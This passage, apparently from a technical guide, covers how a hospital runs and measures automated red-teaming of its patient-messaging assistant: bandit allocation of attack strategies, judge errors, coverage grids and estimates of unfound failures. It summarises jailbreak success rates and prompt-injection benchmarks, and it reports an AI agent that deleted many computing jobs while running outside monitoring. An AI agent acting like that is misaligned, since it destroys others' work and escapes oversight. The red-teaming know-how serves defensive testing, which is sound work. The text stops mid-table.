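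### Duplicates, easy targets and strategies tuned to the judge

Software testers have long struggled to count distinct faults. Their closest equivalent to an automated testing strategy is a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software many unusual inputs to make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warns that one fuzzer can find more crashes than another but the same number of bugs, or fewer. Grouping crashes automatically helps only partly. According to *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software built into devices, grouping crashes by the chain of function calls behind them can count one bug as several, or merge different bugs so that testers overlook one.

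At the hospital, false splits are most likely to inflate B's rate. B assembles cases from lists of drugs, so if triage groups breaches by drug name, a single failure to consider kidney disease could be counted as a separate family for each drug it affects. If B's 18 families came from nine causes, its rate would fall to 0.30 families an hour, the same as A's. Later repairs provide some evidence of whether families share a cause. If a narrow fix for one family also stops the failures in another, they probably do. A broad fix is much weaker evidence, because blocking the phrase "stop taking" would hide several unrelated faults.

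Hu and colleagues count a successful attack as new only if its text is sufficiently different from that of every earlier one. They separately estimate the number of topics, because attacks with different wording can still target the same weakness. They also give each search a fixed computing budget, since a longer search would find more attacks.

A strategy can also do well by choosing easy targets. *State of Jailbreaks*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that some kinds of request get past a model's safeguards much more easily than others, partly because companies have concentrated their defences on a subset of misuse. A breakdown by norm would show, for example, if A looked productive because it spent most of its time on a weakly protected norm about appointment reminders and barely tested medication advice.

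Sometimes a rule is easy to breach because it is vague. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten test requests from a study that had reported very high success rates for prohibited political content. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly be permitted in two. The hospital should likewise check that the "breaches" under its most productive norm are things it wants to prevent.

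The hardest distortion to spot occurs when a strategy adapts to what the judge will flag. Some strategies use a judge's scores to decide what to try next, and others make so many attempts that false alarms accumulate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges against more than 6,000 human labels and found that people did not consistently rate the results as more harmful as strategies refined their attempts. Multiplying each strategy's success rate by the judge's precision on that strategy moved the top-ranked strategy in the paper's main example to last place.

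The judges in that study performed only slightly better than chance on average. But the test was unusually hard because it contained only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the obviously harmless replies. The figure therefore doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on all outputs.

Scoring a strategy with a judge it had no access to removes the most direct way of gaming the measure, but not the mistakes that judges share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, several judges agreed almost unanimously on some types of request and were still consistently wrong. People therefore have to label a random sample of each strategy's flagged cases, even when the automated judges all agree.

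### When a strategy finds less than before

A testing strategy's yield can fall because safeguards have improved. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, the time the Institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours in one model generation, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the time needed has risen for certain models and categories, so the change isn't universal. Better safeguards are the most natural explanation for the increase, since expert testers probably don't get worse with practice.

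An automated strategy can get worse or stop producing new kinds of test. Strategy A may have used up the variety in its stock of past messages, or a software update may have broken it. Hu and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in high scores, which can mean a more effective testing method or a less safe target.

The hospital can tell the two explanations apart by using a fixed reference target, an old version of the system that it never repairs. The loop already has to keep earlier versions for roll-back. Each month, the strategy runs against both the reference target and the current version for the same number of hours, with the same judge and grouping rules. It starts each run with no memory of what worked before, because otherwise it would get better at attacking the old version. The hospital counts every family the strategy finds in this test, including known ones, because a count of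 new families would fall as the record grew.

Suppose A found 12 families in 40 hours on the version now used as the reference target, but finds only four on the current version. If A still finds about 12 on the reference target, it works as well as it did, and the current version is probably more resistant to it. If A finds only four there too, it has become less effective, and its low yield on the current version is no evidence that the system is safer. A result in between suggests that both changes have happened to some degree.

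With counts this small, one month may not be enough to show that A's underlying rate has changed. Even if it hadn't, two equal periods would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 and 4 about 8% of the time, assuming A finds each family independently. The hospital should repeat the test before acting on the result, particularly if it is considering switching A off.

A good result also applies only to strategy A, and none of these measures estimates how many families remain undiscovered. The fixes may have blocked A's wordings without repairing the underlying faults. To check, the hospital can test the current version with a strategy whose findings weren't used in the fixes. If that strategy finds the same families, the fixes have mostly trained the system to recognise A's wordings.

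## Retiring and rotating testing strategies

Last month the hospital ran strategy A for 40 hours, B for 30 and C for 25, and it could divide next month's 95 hours differently. Malomgré and Simoens propose that operators retire weak strategies and activate stronger ones, but they give no rule for deciding when a strategy is weak enough to retire. Switching is easy in their design because all strategies read and write the same kinds of record, so replacing one leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. But a strategy that runs less also produces less evidence about how well it works. If an operator cuts C to two hours a month, it could take a very long time to discover that the cut was a mistake.

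### Four rules for dividing the hours

Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different, unknown payout rates. The gambler has to divide the plays between exploring (learning more about each machine) and exploiting (using the machine that has paid best so far). In the hospital's case, each slot machine is a testing strategy, a play is an hour of running time, and a payout is a new failure family.

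Horal and colleagues, whose competition judges appeared in the previous section, compared four rules for choosing which strategy to run next:

- Round-robin takes the strategies in turn, whatever they have found.
- Epsilon-greedy usually runs the strategy with the best record, but with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to the success rate of any strategy that has had few trials, then runs the strategy with the highest total.
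- Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each strategy, draws one value at random from each range and runs the strategy with the highest draw. The ranges narrow as results come in.

The UCB score for strategy $i$ is

$$\text{UCB}_i = \hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the strategy's success rate so far, $n_i$ is the number of trials it has had, $n$ is the number of trials across all strategies, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

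These rules would allocate hours to the hospital's strategies very differently. If no hour produced more than one new family, the success rates per hour are 0.30 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.20 for C. Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 would give B about 80 of the next 100 hours and the other two about 10 each. UCB with $c$ at 2 gives scores of 0.97 for A, 1.38 for B and 1.05 for C, so B runs next. C scores higher than A despite its lower success rate because it has had fewer hours. If B kept succeeding at the same rate, UCB would next run C after about 50 hours. Thompson sampling, starting with every success rate equally plausible, would choose B for the next hour with a probability above 99% and C with a probability below 1 in 700.

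The textbook problem assumes constant payout rates, but the hospital's rates change. Each family counts as new only once, so B's rate should fall as it works through its lists of drugs and symptoms. A new version of the assistant could also raise or lower any strategy's rate. Researchers call such problems non-stationary, and *Multi-Drafter Speculative Decoding with Alignment Feedback* (2026), a paper on speeding up language models, notes that solving them requires careful management of past information. Old successes can hide a decline. If B stopped finding anything today, its estimated rate under Thompson sampling would take about 30 hours of testing to fall to A's level, which is a month at B's present pace. Giving recent results more weight shortens the delay.

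### What happened when software chose

Horal and colleagues tested the four rules on three AI models, with seven attack strategies to choose from. Each run consisted of 200 round-robin trials, then 200 under one of the rules. The table shows the success rates in the second stage, as scored by automated judges.

| Model under test | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
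| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

Using past results helped on every model, but far more on Claude. On Llama, even the least successful strategy worked in 55% of its round-robin trials, so a better choice of strategy couldn't add much. It's unclear which of the last two rules is better, because their largest gap, ten successes in 200 trials on Claude, could easily be due to chance.

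Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition because it performed well and kept using many strategies. In 200 trials on Claude, Thompson sampling had used only two of the seven strategies, while UCB had used them all. But UCB didn't guarantee variety. In one round of the competition, it divided 200 trials on each of five systems among seven strategies and left 13 of the 35 strategy-system pairs untested. After poor early results, one strategy got no trials on two systems, yet it succeeded in two-thirds of its 48 trials on another.

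UCB can also explore too much. When Horal and colleagues used it to choose among ten topics for each attack, it spread the trials almost evenly because each topic had so few trials. With 20 trials per topic, 200 in total and $c$ at 2, the exploration bonus would be about 1.03, which is larger than any possible difference between two success rates. They used epsilon-greedy to choose topics instead.

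Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, used a language model to choose strategies. It consulted a memory of past results, which held each strategy's success rate, cost and number of runs, along with similar earlier cases and what had worked on them. They tested the system on GPT-4o, using requests from a public set of 240:

| Version | Success rate | Queries per test case |
|---|---|---|
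| With memory | 0.69 | 16 |
| Without memory | 0.43 | 24 |
| Random selection | 0.12 | 20 |

Removing the memory cut the success rate by 0.26 and increased the number of queries by half. The version without memory still did much better than random selection, so the language model's general knowledge seems to have mattered at least as much as the records. This comparison covers one target model and doesn't show whether a simple rule such as UCB would have used the same records equally well.

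How strongly software should favour past successes was the subject of a larger experiment by Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. Each trial combined a request and a tactic from a library with hundreds of millions of possible pairs. A small neural network scored 500 randomly chosen pairs at a time, using a form of Thompson sampling, and learned from the result of the one it selected. Once a pair had succeeded, the software never used it again. The researchers ran an aggressive version, which concentrated on whatever had worked, and a milder one, which explored more. They differed in a single setting. These are the results of 10,000 trials on Llama-3-70B:

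| | Random choice | Milder bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of those requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

The aggressive version had almost three times as many successes as the milder one, but they came from fewer requests, and those requests were more alike. It used more tactics, though, so which version was more varied depends on whether one counts requests or tactics. The pattern was the same on the other two models. Variety of requests probably matters more for the hospital, because it is closer to the number of different things that can go wrong.

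The narrowing was gradual. On another model, Mistral-7B, the aggressive version's first 500 successes were as varied as the milder version's, with an average similarity of about 0.15 between requests. By the end of the run, the aggressive version's average similarity had risen to 0.33, while the milder version's had barely changed. An operator who checked variety only in the first week could easily miss the narrowing.

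All three studies rewarded successful attacks, but the hospital wants new failure families and found only 35 last month, which gives an automatic allocator very little to learn from. Software is likely to be more useful for choosing what each strategy tests next, because hundreds of candidates a month provide quicker feedback. Operators can review the split between A, B and C once a month.

### Whether to retire A or C

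The data don't justify retiring C for low yield. C found the fewest families per hour, 0.20 against A's 0.30, but the counts are small. If finds occur independently at a constant rate, as in a Poisson process, the 95% intervals are about 0.16 to 0.52 for A and 0.06 to 0.47 for C, so they mostly overlap. If the two strategies had the same true rate, C would still do this badly or worse about 31% of the time. Even if the true rates were 0.30 and 0.20, the hospital would need to run both strategies at their present hours for about a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

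With severity weights, A looks weaker than C. A's interval stays at 0.16 to 0.52 because its families have a weight of 1, while C's becomes 0.65 to 4.7, so the two no longer overlap. If two of C's five families were false alarms, C's interval would be 0.25 to 3.5 and would overlap with A's again.

A also takes the most staff time per family, so running it less would be reasonable, but its link to real patients' messages is a reason to keep it.

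Retiring a strategy permanently also differs from setting a monthly allocation. Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, studies a bandit problem in which a single final choice follows a fixed amount of exploration. The Gittins index, a classic rule that is optimal for collecting rewards along the way, is not optimal for this problem. An allocator that finds many failures each month may therefore be a poor guide to which strategy the hospital should retire.

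### From full running to retirement

The hospital should first set a minimum trial, so that it doesn't retire a strategy because of a few unlucky weeks. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a bandit to choose among styles of attack, points out that identifying the best option with high confidence takes a certain number of queries. When finds are rare, a strategy with a true rate of $r$ families an hour finds nothing in $H$ hours with probability $e^{-rH}$, which is about 5% when $H = 3/r$. If the hospital considers 0.10 families an hour the lowest rate worth paying for, the minimum trial is 30 hours. For severe failures it might accept 0.02 an hour, which means 150 hours. C has run for 25 hours, so it hasn't completed either trial.

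Next, whoever proposes retiring a strategy should write down why, because the reason determines what to do and when to try it again. The reference target (the old version that the hospital never repairs) helps tell some reasons apart.

| Reason | Response | When to try again |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault makes the strategy find less on the reference target | Repair it | As soon as it works |
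| The strategy has used up its material | Run it less and add new material | When the new material is ready |
| It still works on the reference target but finds little on the current version | Run it less | At the next model version or large update batch |
| Another strategy finds the same families at lower cost | Run the costlier one less | When the cheaper one changes or stops |

Before retiring a strategy, operators need to check whether any norm would lose its only test. Coverage displays, covered in the next section, can show this. Suppose a norm requires the assistant to recognise an emergency described in everyday language. B assembles its cases from clinical terms, and C only varies the failures that people supply, so perhaps only A tests this norm. The hospital would then have to keep A or make another strategy test the norm before retiring A.

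Strategies can also depend on each other. Zhou and colleagues found that many of the best combinations included strategies that did poorly alone. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the best pair succeeded 83% of the time, while one member reached 63% by itself and the other no more than 40%. An operator who ranked strategies separately might have retired the weaker one. At the hospital, retiring A would also weaken C if many of the failures that staff give C come from A's findings.

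A strategy runs for fewer hours for a period before it is removed. The hospital could cut A from 40 hours a month to 10 for three months and give the other 30 to B. If people check every candidate, they would spend 1,800 fewer minutes a month on A's candidates and 900 more on B's. At its old rate, A would find about nine families over the three months. It would find three or fewer only about 2% of the time at that rate, so a result that low would be good evidence of a decline.

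Retiring strategy A shouldn't erase what it found. Its 120 verified breaches are already in the loop's permanent record, but the hospital should also add them to the regression tests that every update batch has to pass. These tests guard against the return of old faults but can't discover new ones, because their cases are fixed, so the hospital should also keep the strategy's program and settings in a form that still runs.

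Every retired strategy also needs a retrial date, perhaps six months away, and a list of events that bring it forward. The most obvious event is a new model version, since results can differ greatly between models. Horal and colleagues cite earlier research in which one attack method succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Old records still have some value. Zymet and colleagues tested how well an aggressive bandit trained on one model worked on another without retraining. In one direction it kept 98% of the success rate of a bandit trained on the target model, but in the other it kept only 56%.

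If the hospital had four retired strategies, retrying each for the full 30 hours after a new model version would take 120 hours, more than a month's total. It could instead start with 10 hours each and continue only with those that find something. A strategy with a true rate of 0.30 would pass this first screening 95% of the time, though a strategy that looks for rare, severe failures would need longer. Each retrial should start a new record, because UCB gives little-tested strategies a bonus so that they get tried, and counting the old trials would shrink it.

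### A floor under every strategy, and decisions for people

If the hospital lets software divide the hours, it should set a minimum for each active strategy. Otherwise a rule like Thompson sampling could practically retire C after one ordinary month, without anyone having decided to. The software would then have almost no new data about C, so it would be slow to detect if C became useful again.

With a floor of 10 hours a month, C would normally find about two families. If a new model version tripled its rate, C would find about six. At the old rate, it would find six or more less than 2% of the time. A and C would find about five families in their 20 reserved hours, whereas B would find 12 in the same time if its rate held up. Weighted by severity, though, the totals are 23 for A and C and 24 for B, so the floor would barely lower the weighted total.

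Software can make frequent, small changes that are easy to reverse. People should decide on changes that remove a source of evidence or alter what the software is trying to find:

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Moving hours between strategies, above the floor | Software, between rounds of testing |
| Pausing a strategy that floods the verification queue | Software or any operator |
| Changing a floor, or how much the software explores | One operator |
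| Changing what counts as a success, including the severity weights | Two operators |
| Retiring a strategy or cancelling its retrial | Two operators, with a written reason |

The first row lets the software act only between rounds, so each round has a fixed plan that operators can inspect. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) does something similar on a smaller scale. It fixes the order of attacks before each test request and uses the results only to plan later requests.

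The register of settings lets any operator switch a strategy off, but the pause should expire after a month. Otherwise it could become a retirement that nobody approved. Requiring two people to approve a retirement would add little work, since a hospital with three strategies should rarely retire one.

Operators also need to see how the software has used its share of the decisions. *Red-Bandit* suggests diagnosing a model's particular weaknesses from the attack styles that a bandit settles on. The same display could show each strategy's share of the hours, the date of its last full trial and the similarity of its recent finds. A rise in similarity, like the one on Mistral-7B, would prompt an operator to make the software explore more before its search became too narrow.

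## Showing what has been tested and what has not

Before the hospital retires strategy A, its operators need to know which norms would lose their only test. They can look this up on a coverage display, which compares the tests that the loop has run with a list of those it could have run. The length of that list is the denominator of the coverage percentage, so displays that use different lists can show very different percentages for the same tests.

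### Four ways to count

The simplest denominator for coverage is the number of norms. Last month the loop tested each of the hospital's 20 norms at least once, so coverage by norm was 100%.

The assistant may obey a norm in one situation and break it in another, so the hospital also divides its traffic into five situations. Four are first messages about appointments, medicines, test results and symptoms, and the fifth is follow-up messages. Twenty norms in five situations make a grid of 100 cells, and the loop has tested 80 of them. The 20 untested cells are the whole follow-up column, because A, B and C have so far produced only single messages.

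Follow-ups make up 35% of the day's replies, so coverage weighted by traffic is 65%. The remaining 17,500 replies a day belong to a kind of conversation that the loop has never tested.

| Denominator | Usual display | Last month | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | List or bar chart | 100% | Situations in which nobody tested the norm |
| Norm-by-situation cells | Grid | 80% | How often each situation occurs |
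| Live traffic | Trend line | 65% | Rare cases, however severe |
| The model's internal representations | Cluster map | Not measured | Failures unlike the examples behind the map |

On a grid, an empty row or column is easy to spot. But someone has to choose the rows and columns, and a finer grid lowers coverage even if the testing stays the same. If patients write in three languages and the loop has tested only one, adding language to the grid increases it to 300 cells and lowers coverage to 27%.

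Traffic weighting stops rarely used cells from dominating the coverage figure, but it gives rare dangers almost no weight. The 40 drafts a day that propose a dose change make up 0.08% of traffic, so a hospital that had never tested one could still report coverage of 99.92%. The figure also changes with patients' habits, so it is best shown as a trend line. If follow-ups rose to 45% of replies, coverage would drop to 55% even though the loop had lost no tests. Operators need the grid beside the trend line, with the most severe norms marked.

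Every denominator also needs a rule for when something counts as tested. If $n$ independent tests all pass, the hospital can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This limit is 95% after one test, about 10% after 30 and about 1% after 300. Each cell should therefore show the number of tests, the date of the last one and the version tested. Untested cells, cells with no known failure and cells with open failures need different colours, or a cell that failed every test will look as well covered as one that passed 300. The hospital can count the clean tests from its log of every attempt.

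Some researchers use "coverage" in almost the opposite sense. Hu and colleagues divide their tests into 14 policies in eight languages, and count a combination of policy and language as covered only if their method finds more than 1,000 different successful attacks in 10,000 tries. A high score is therefore a sign of weakness in the tested system, and an operator would be wrong to find it reassuring.

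### Two percentages for the same public tests

Public test sets for attacks on language models have the same problem. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 507 types of attack into a grid of 24 cells, based on four attacker goals and six kinds of defence that an attack might get round. Of these attacks, 401 come from published papers and the rest from the researchers' own reasoning about threats. The paper then marks the cells that three benchmarks cover. HarmBench tests whether a model can be led to produce harmful output, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether instructions hidden in outside data can take over an AI agent.

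Together the three benchmarks cover at most six cells, or 25%. Yet those cells hold about 80% of the catalogued attack types, because researchers have published most about the areas that the benchmarks test. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, since the higher one measures research attention rather than danger. Their objection is fair, but counting cells is also somewhat arbitrary, because it gives equal weight to a cell with 125 attack types and one with none. A hospital would do better to weight the cells by its own traffic and by the harm a failure could do.

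In the audit's table, HarmBench covers four cells that neither of the other benchmarks covers, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two. Passing both agent benchmarks therefore covers no more of the grid than passing one. The table does not support the statement in the audit's summary that the three benchmarks have no overlapping cells.

None of the benchmarks covers attacks that disrupt a service, and neither do three others that Iyer and colleagues checked. One published attack of this kind cut a model's throughput to 1% of capacity with five requests a minute. The hospital's grid also omits such attacks, because its norms are about what replies contain. It has no row for attacks that slow the evaluator, so operators would not see an empty cell showing that the loop has never tested one.

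Sorting cases into cells adds more error. When a second AI model re-sorted 200 of the attacks, it chose the same cell for 80.5% of them. People agreed on the cell only slightly more often, for 86.1% of 115 attacks. The hospital should have two people independently sort a sample of its tests before it relies on cell counts.

### Coverage inside the model

A grid reflects categories that people chose. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much of a model's own representation of harmful requests a test set covers. It uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads a text.

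They begin with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm they want to test, and record the hidden states in four middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions in which these states vary most. In one model, one direction corresponded to deception and another to violence and weapons. Each test prompt $x$ gets a score for each direction $j$,

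$$f_j(x) = v_j^T(h(x) - \mu_0),$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's hidden state, $\mu_0$ is the average for the calibration set and $v_j$ is the direction.

Six measures then summarise how much of this space the tests reach. One is the share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly. Another is how many of 32 clusters of calibration prompts contain at least one test. An operator could view those clusters on a map that shows each test as a dot and leaves untested areas blank. But the map reduces 64 dimensions to two, so dots that look close together may be far apart.

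Wei and colleagues tested whether the score responds to variety by comparing sets of 100 prompts drawn from two, five and ten categories of harm. Averaged over three models, the combined score was 21% higher with five categories than with two, and 52% higher with ten. Older measures, which track the activity of individual neurons, changed by −4% and +1%. Every set had 100 prompts, so the number of prompts can't explain the difference.

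The calibration set determines the total against which coverage is measured. Wei and colleagues built calibration sets from only two categories, then ran tests that shared both, one or neither of those categories. The score fell by 10% when the tests shared one category and by 25% when they shared neither. A hospital that calibrated only on medication errors would therefore get a map that undervalued privacy tests and had no blank area to show when they were missing.

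Reworded prompts also raise the score somewhat, even though they test nothing new. On one of the two datasets, adding reworded copies of existing prompts raised the score by 6.7%, compared with 11.0% for the same number of new prompts. Strategy A could therefore fill in part of the map just by rewording prompts.

The hospital may not be able to use the method, because it requires access to hidden states, which vendors of closed models don't normally provide. Wei and colleagues tested it only on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method is also designed to give harmless prompts almost no credit. That makes sense for tests of malicious users, but the hospital's failures mostly begin with an ordinary question from a patient. The hospital would have to calibrate the method on its own verified breaches, which Wei and colleagues did not test.

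### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have long used the number of species a survey recorded only once or twice to estimate how many it missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same statistics to software testing, treating kinds of program behaviour as species. At the hospital, failure families take the place of species. Last month's 156 verified breaches fall into 35 families, of which 14 appeared once and seven twice.

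The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next breach belongs to a new family. It divides the number of families seen once, $f_1$, by the number of breaches, $n$:

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{14}{156} \approx 9\%.$$

Of the 156 breaches, 14 are the only one in their family, so each of them would have revealed a new family if it had been found last. A breach picked at random has a 14 in 156 chance of being one of these.

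A related estimator, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the total number of families. It also uses the number seen twice, $f_2$:

$$35 + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 35 + \frac{14^2}{2 \times 7} = 49.$$

At least 14 families probably remain unseen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the same statistics can project what further testing would find. With these figures, another 156 breaches from the same sources should reveal about nine new families and lower the chance that the next breach belongs to a new family to about 3%.

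The method is useful even where the loop has found no breaches. If 400 tests of one norm produced no breach and 12 kinds of case appeared only once, the chance that the next test belongs to a new kind is 3%. The chance that it exposes a first failure is at most about 3%, provided that any failing case would count as a new kind.

These estimates are rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimator's expected squared error can be as large as about $0.62/n$. With 156 breaches, that means a typical error of up to 6 percentage points on an estimate of 9%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds whatever the true frequencies are, but with 156 breaches it guarantees only that the estimate is within 41 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence.

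A larger problem is that the mathematics assumes random sampling. The version in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) assumes that every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. A safety loop breaks that assumption whenever it directs its search or repairs the system.

Consider the search first. Suppose last month's breaches divide like this:

| | A | B | C | All |
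|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified breaches | 120 | 30 | 6 | 156 |
| Families | 12 | 18 | 5 | 35 |
| Families seen once | 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Families seen twice | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Chance that the next breach is new | 0% | 33% | 67% | 9% |

The overall figure is low mainly because A keeps finding the same 12 families. If the hospital moved 30 of A's 40 hours to B, the mix of breaches would change and the overall chance would rise to 25%, even though the assistant would be no less safe. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes a method that makes a separate estimate for each source and uses these estimates to choose where to look next. The hospital could do the same, but C's 67% is close to meaningless because it comes from only six breaches.

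Strategies that learn from their results also distort the counts. A strategy that keeps trying variations on a success finds the same families repeatedly, which makes the search look more complete than it is. One that avoids anything it has already used, like the software Zymet and colleagues tested, adds families seen only once, which has the opposite effect.

Repairs distort the estimates too, because a family that the hospital has fixed can't appear again. Suppose the hospital had repaired three of the seven twice-seen families right after their first breach. The record would show 17 families seen once and four seen twice, and Chao1 would estimate 71 families instead of 49. Faster repair would have made the assistant look much worse, even though it began the month with the same faults.

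The hospital can avoid much of this by basing the estimate on the current version's run in the monthly comparison with the reference target, as long as it makes no repairs during that run. But even a perfect estimate covers only the failures that A, B and C can reach. None of the three produces follow-up messages, so the 49 don't include failures that occur only in follow-ups.

### The evaluator's doubt and the loop's ignorance

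The live system also needs a measure of gaps in testing, because it has to handle replies unlike any that have been tested. Audit coverage uncertainty, $u_a$, provides this measure for a whole class of cases, whereas the evaluator's doubt, $u$, applies to a single reply.

In the earlier example of the dizzy patient, $u$ was low and $u_a$ was high. The reverse can happen with a question about a lab result when the evidence conflicts, because the evaluator may be unsure about this case even if staff have checked hundreds like it. Testing more cases of the same kind would help with the dizziness message but probably not with the lab result, which needs better evidence or a person's judgement. If a display merged the two numbers into one "uncertainty" score, operators could not tell which action to take.

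In the patient-portal software by Malomgré and Simoens, a class is a combination of case type, state of the evidence and urgency, and update batches add classes to the list of audited ones. The batch that blocked "stop taking" after the warfarin draft also marked all routine medication questions with conflicting evidence as audited. A single failed test therefore cut $u_a$ from 0.85 to 0.15 for the whole class, although a confirmed failure is, if anything, a reason to examine the class more closely.

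This affects how to interpret the demonstration's results, in which escalations fell from 60% of the 15 test cases to 40% after one batch and 0% after two. Malomgré and Simoens ran the same cases each time and specified in advance whether each draft should end up blocked or approved. Each batch repaired at most one flaw, so two repairs were enough to end all nine escalations.

The paper attributes the change from escalation to approval for the three drafts to the new audit status, since the drafts themselves stayed the same. Escalations can fall in this way even if the audit was poor, so the fall doesn't show that the newly audited classes are safer.

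A hospital would have a strong incentive to apply the label too early. Under the basic policy, the system would hold back all 17,500 follow-up replies a day, but staff can check only 120. Marking the class as audited would clear the queue at once.

A better rule would tie $u_a$ to the number of clean checks, meaning checks that find no failure, by people or software that had no part in the repair. The hospital could set $u_a = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, the highest failure rate still plausible after $n$ clean checks. It would be 0.95 after one check and 0.45 after five, and would fall below 0.10 only after 29. A confirmed failure or a new model version would reset the count. Five types of case, four states of evidence and three levels of urgency make 60 classes, and checking each one 29 times by hand would take 10,440 minutes, more than 14 days of the hospital's entire review time. Software would therefore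 have to do most of the checking, with people auditing a sample of its verdicts.

When escalations fall, the hospital can draw fresh cases from the classes that have just left the queue and have people who haven't seen the repair judge the replies. If they judge the replies to be sound, the escalations were probably unnecessary. If they find failures, the loop has stopped escalating cases that still need human help.

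### Acting on a gap

The design by Malomgré and Simoens gives operators three ways to direct testing at a gap, and the right one depends on why the gap exists.

Raising a norm's severity works when the strategies can already produce the right cases but have been producing other ones. It wouldn't fill the hospital's follow-up column, because strategies A, B and C would only test the norm on more single messages.

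When no existing rule covers a harm, the fix is to add a norm. For example, the hospital may have no rule against the assistant contradicting, in a follow-up, advice it gave two messages earlier. The new norm applies only to follow-ups, so it adds one untested cell and lowers grid coverage from 80% to 79%. A norm that applied in all five situations would lower it to 76%. Managers who set a coverage target would therefore discourage staff from writing rules that patients need. The display should mark such a drop as a change in the denominator.

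When the strategies can't produce the right kind of case, an operator can supply one through seeded search. The operator might write a conversation in which a patient asks about a blood-pressure tablet, gets an answer and then adds, "I forgot to say that I'm pregnant." Strategy C could then change the drug, replace pregnancy with kidney disease, or move the crucial detail to a later message. Each suspected breach references its seed, so the hospital can see which seeds led to real failures.

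Running 29 checks in each of the 20 empty cells would take 3,480 minutes by hand, or nearly five days of review time. The hospital could start with its four most severe norms, which would take 696 minutes, just under one day. Variants of one conversation are not independent tests, so each cell needs several seeds, preferably from different people. Some seeds should come from real follow-ups, because staff tend to write tests for failures they can already imagine, and live incidents can suggest others. The hospital should leave seeded results out of its Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates because operators chose where to look.

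If the seeds expose failures, the hospital shouldn't rely on staff to keep writing them. It could extend strategy A to reword whole conversations from its stock of past messages, so the loop tests follow-ups every month.

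## Choosing which cases reach a person

Operators can write test conversations for the gaps they know about, but patients also send messages that nobody thought to test. The hospital's staff have time for 120 checks a day, and the bad replies are scattered among 50,000 replies. Incident surfacing means choosing which cases the staff check. Software flags suspicious replies, filters and groups the flags, and shows the most important ones to a person.

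### What raises a flag

Most of the triggers in the table below come from the escalation rules of Malomgré and Simoens. Their design also opens a case when the evaluator hints at a kind of rule that the loop has no category for. Their rules don't include user complaints, which the hospital should add.

| Trigger | What it may point to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| High doubt in the evaluator | Thin or conflicting evidence | Confident mistakes |
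| Poor audit coverage | A kind of case that nobody has checked | Failures in classes already marked as audited |
| Repeated blocking and redrafting | A request that the assistant can't answer within the rules | Bad drafts that pass the first time |
| Anomaly in the totals | A faulty release, or a change in what patients ask | Failures too rare to move the totals |
| Complaint from a patient or clinician | Harm that the software didn't recognise | Harm that nobody noticed |

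Repeated redrafting deserves suspicion because each new draft is another chance for a bad one to pass the evaluator. If the evaluator catches 90% of bad drafts, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five bad drafts will pass. The trigger for human review should therefore count failed drafts that came before a passing reply, as well as requests that never got an answer.

An anomaly appears in totals, so it doesn't show which replies are suspicious. If the number of blocked drafts doubles after a release, the software has to pick a few of the newly blocked drafts at random for someone to read.

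Complaints are valuable because they don't depend on the hospital's detectors. A risk report by Anthropic lists reporting mechanisms for external users alongside its automated monitoring. Sometimes people discover a problem only through the damage it causes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a later report by the company, describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs while running outside the company's monitoring. Staff learned of it from the missing jobs.

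### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 50 of the day's 50,000 replies are harmful, and that the automatic triggers together flag 90% of harmful replies (their recall) and 2% of harmless ones (their false-alarm rate). A second, slower check then compares each flagged reply with the patient's chart, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
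|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 | 0.1% |
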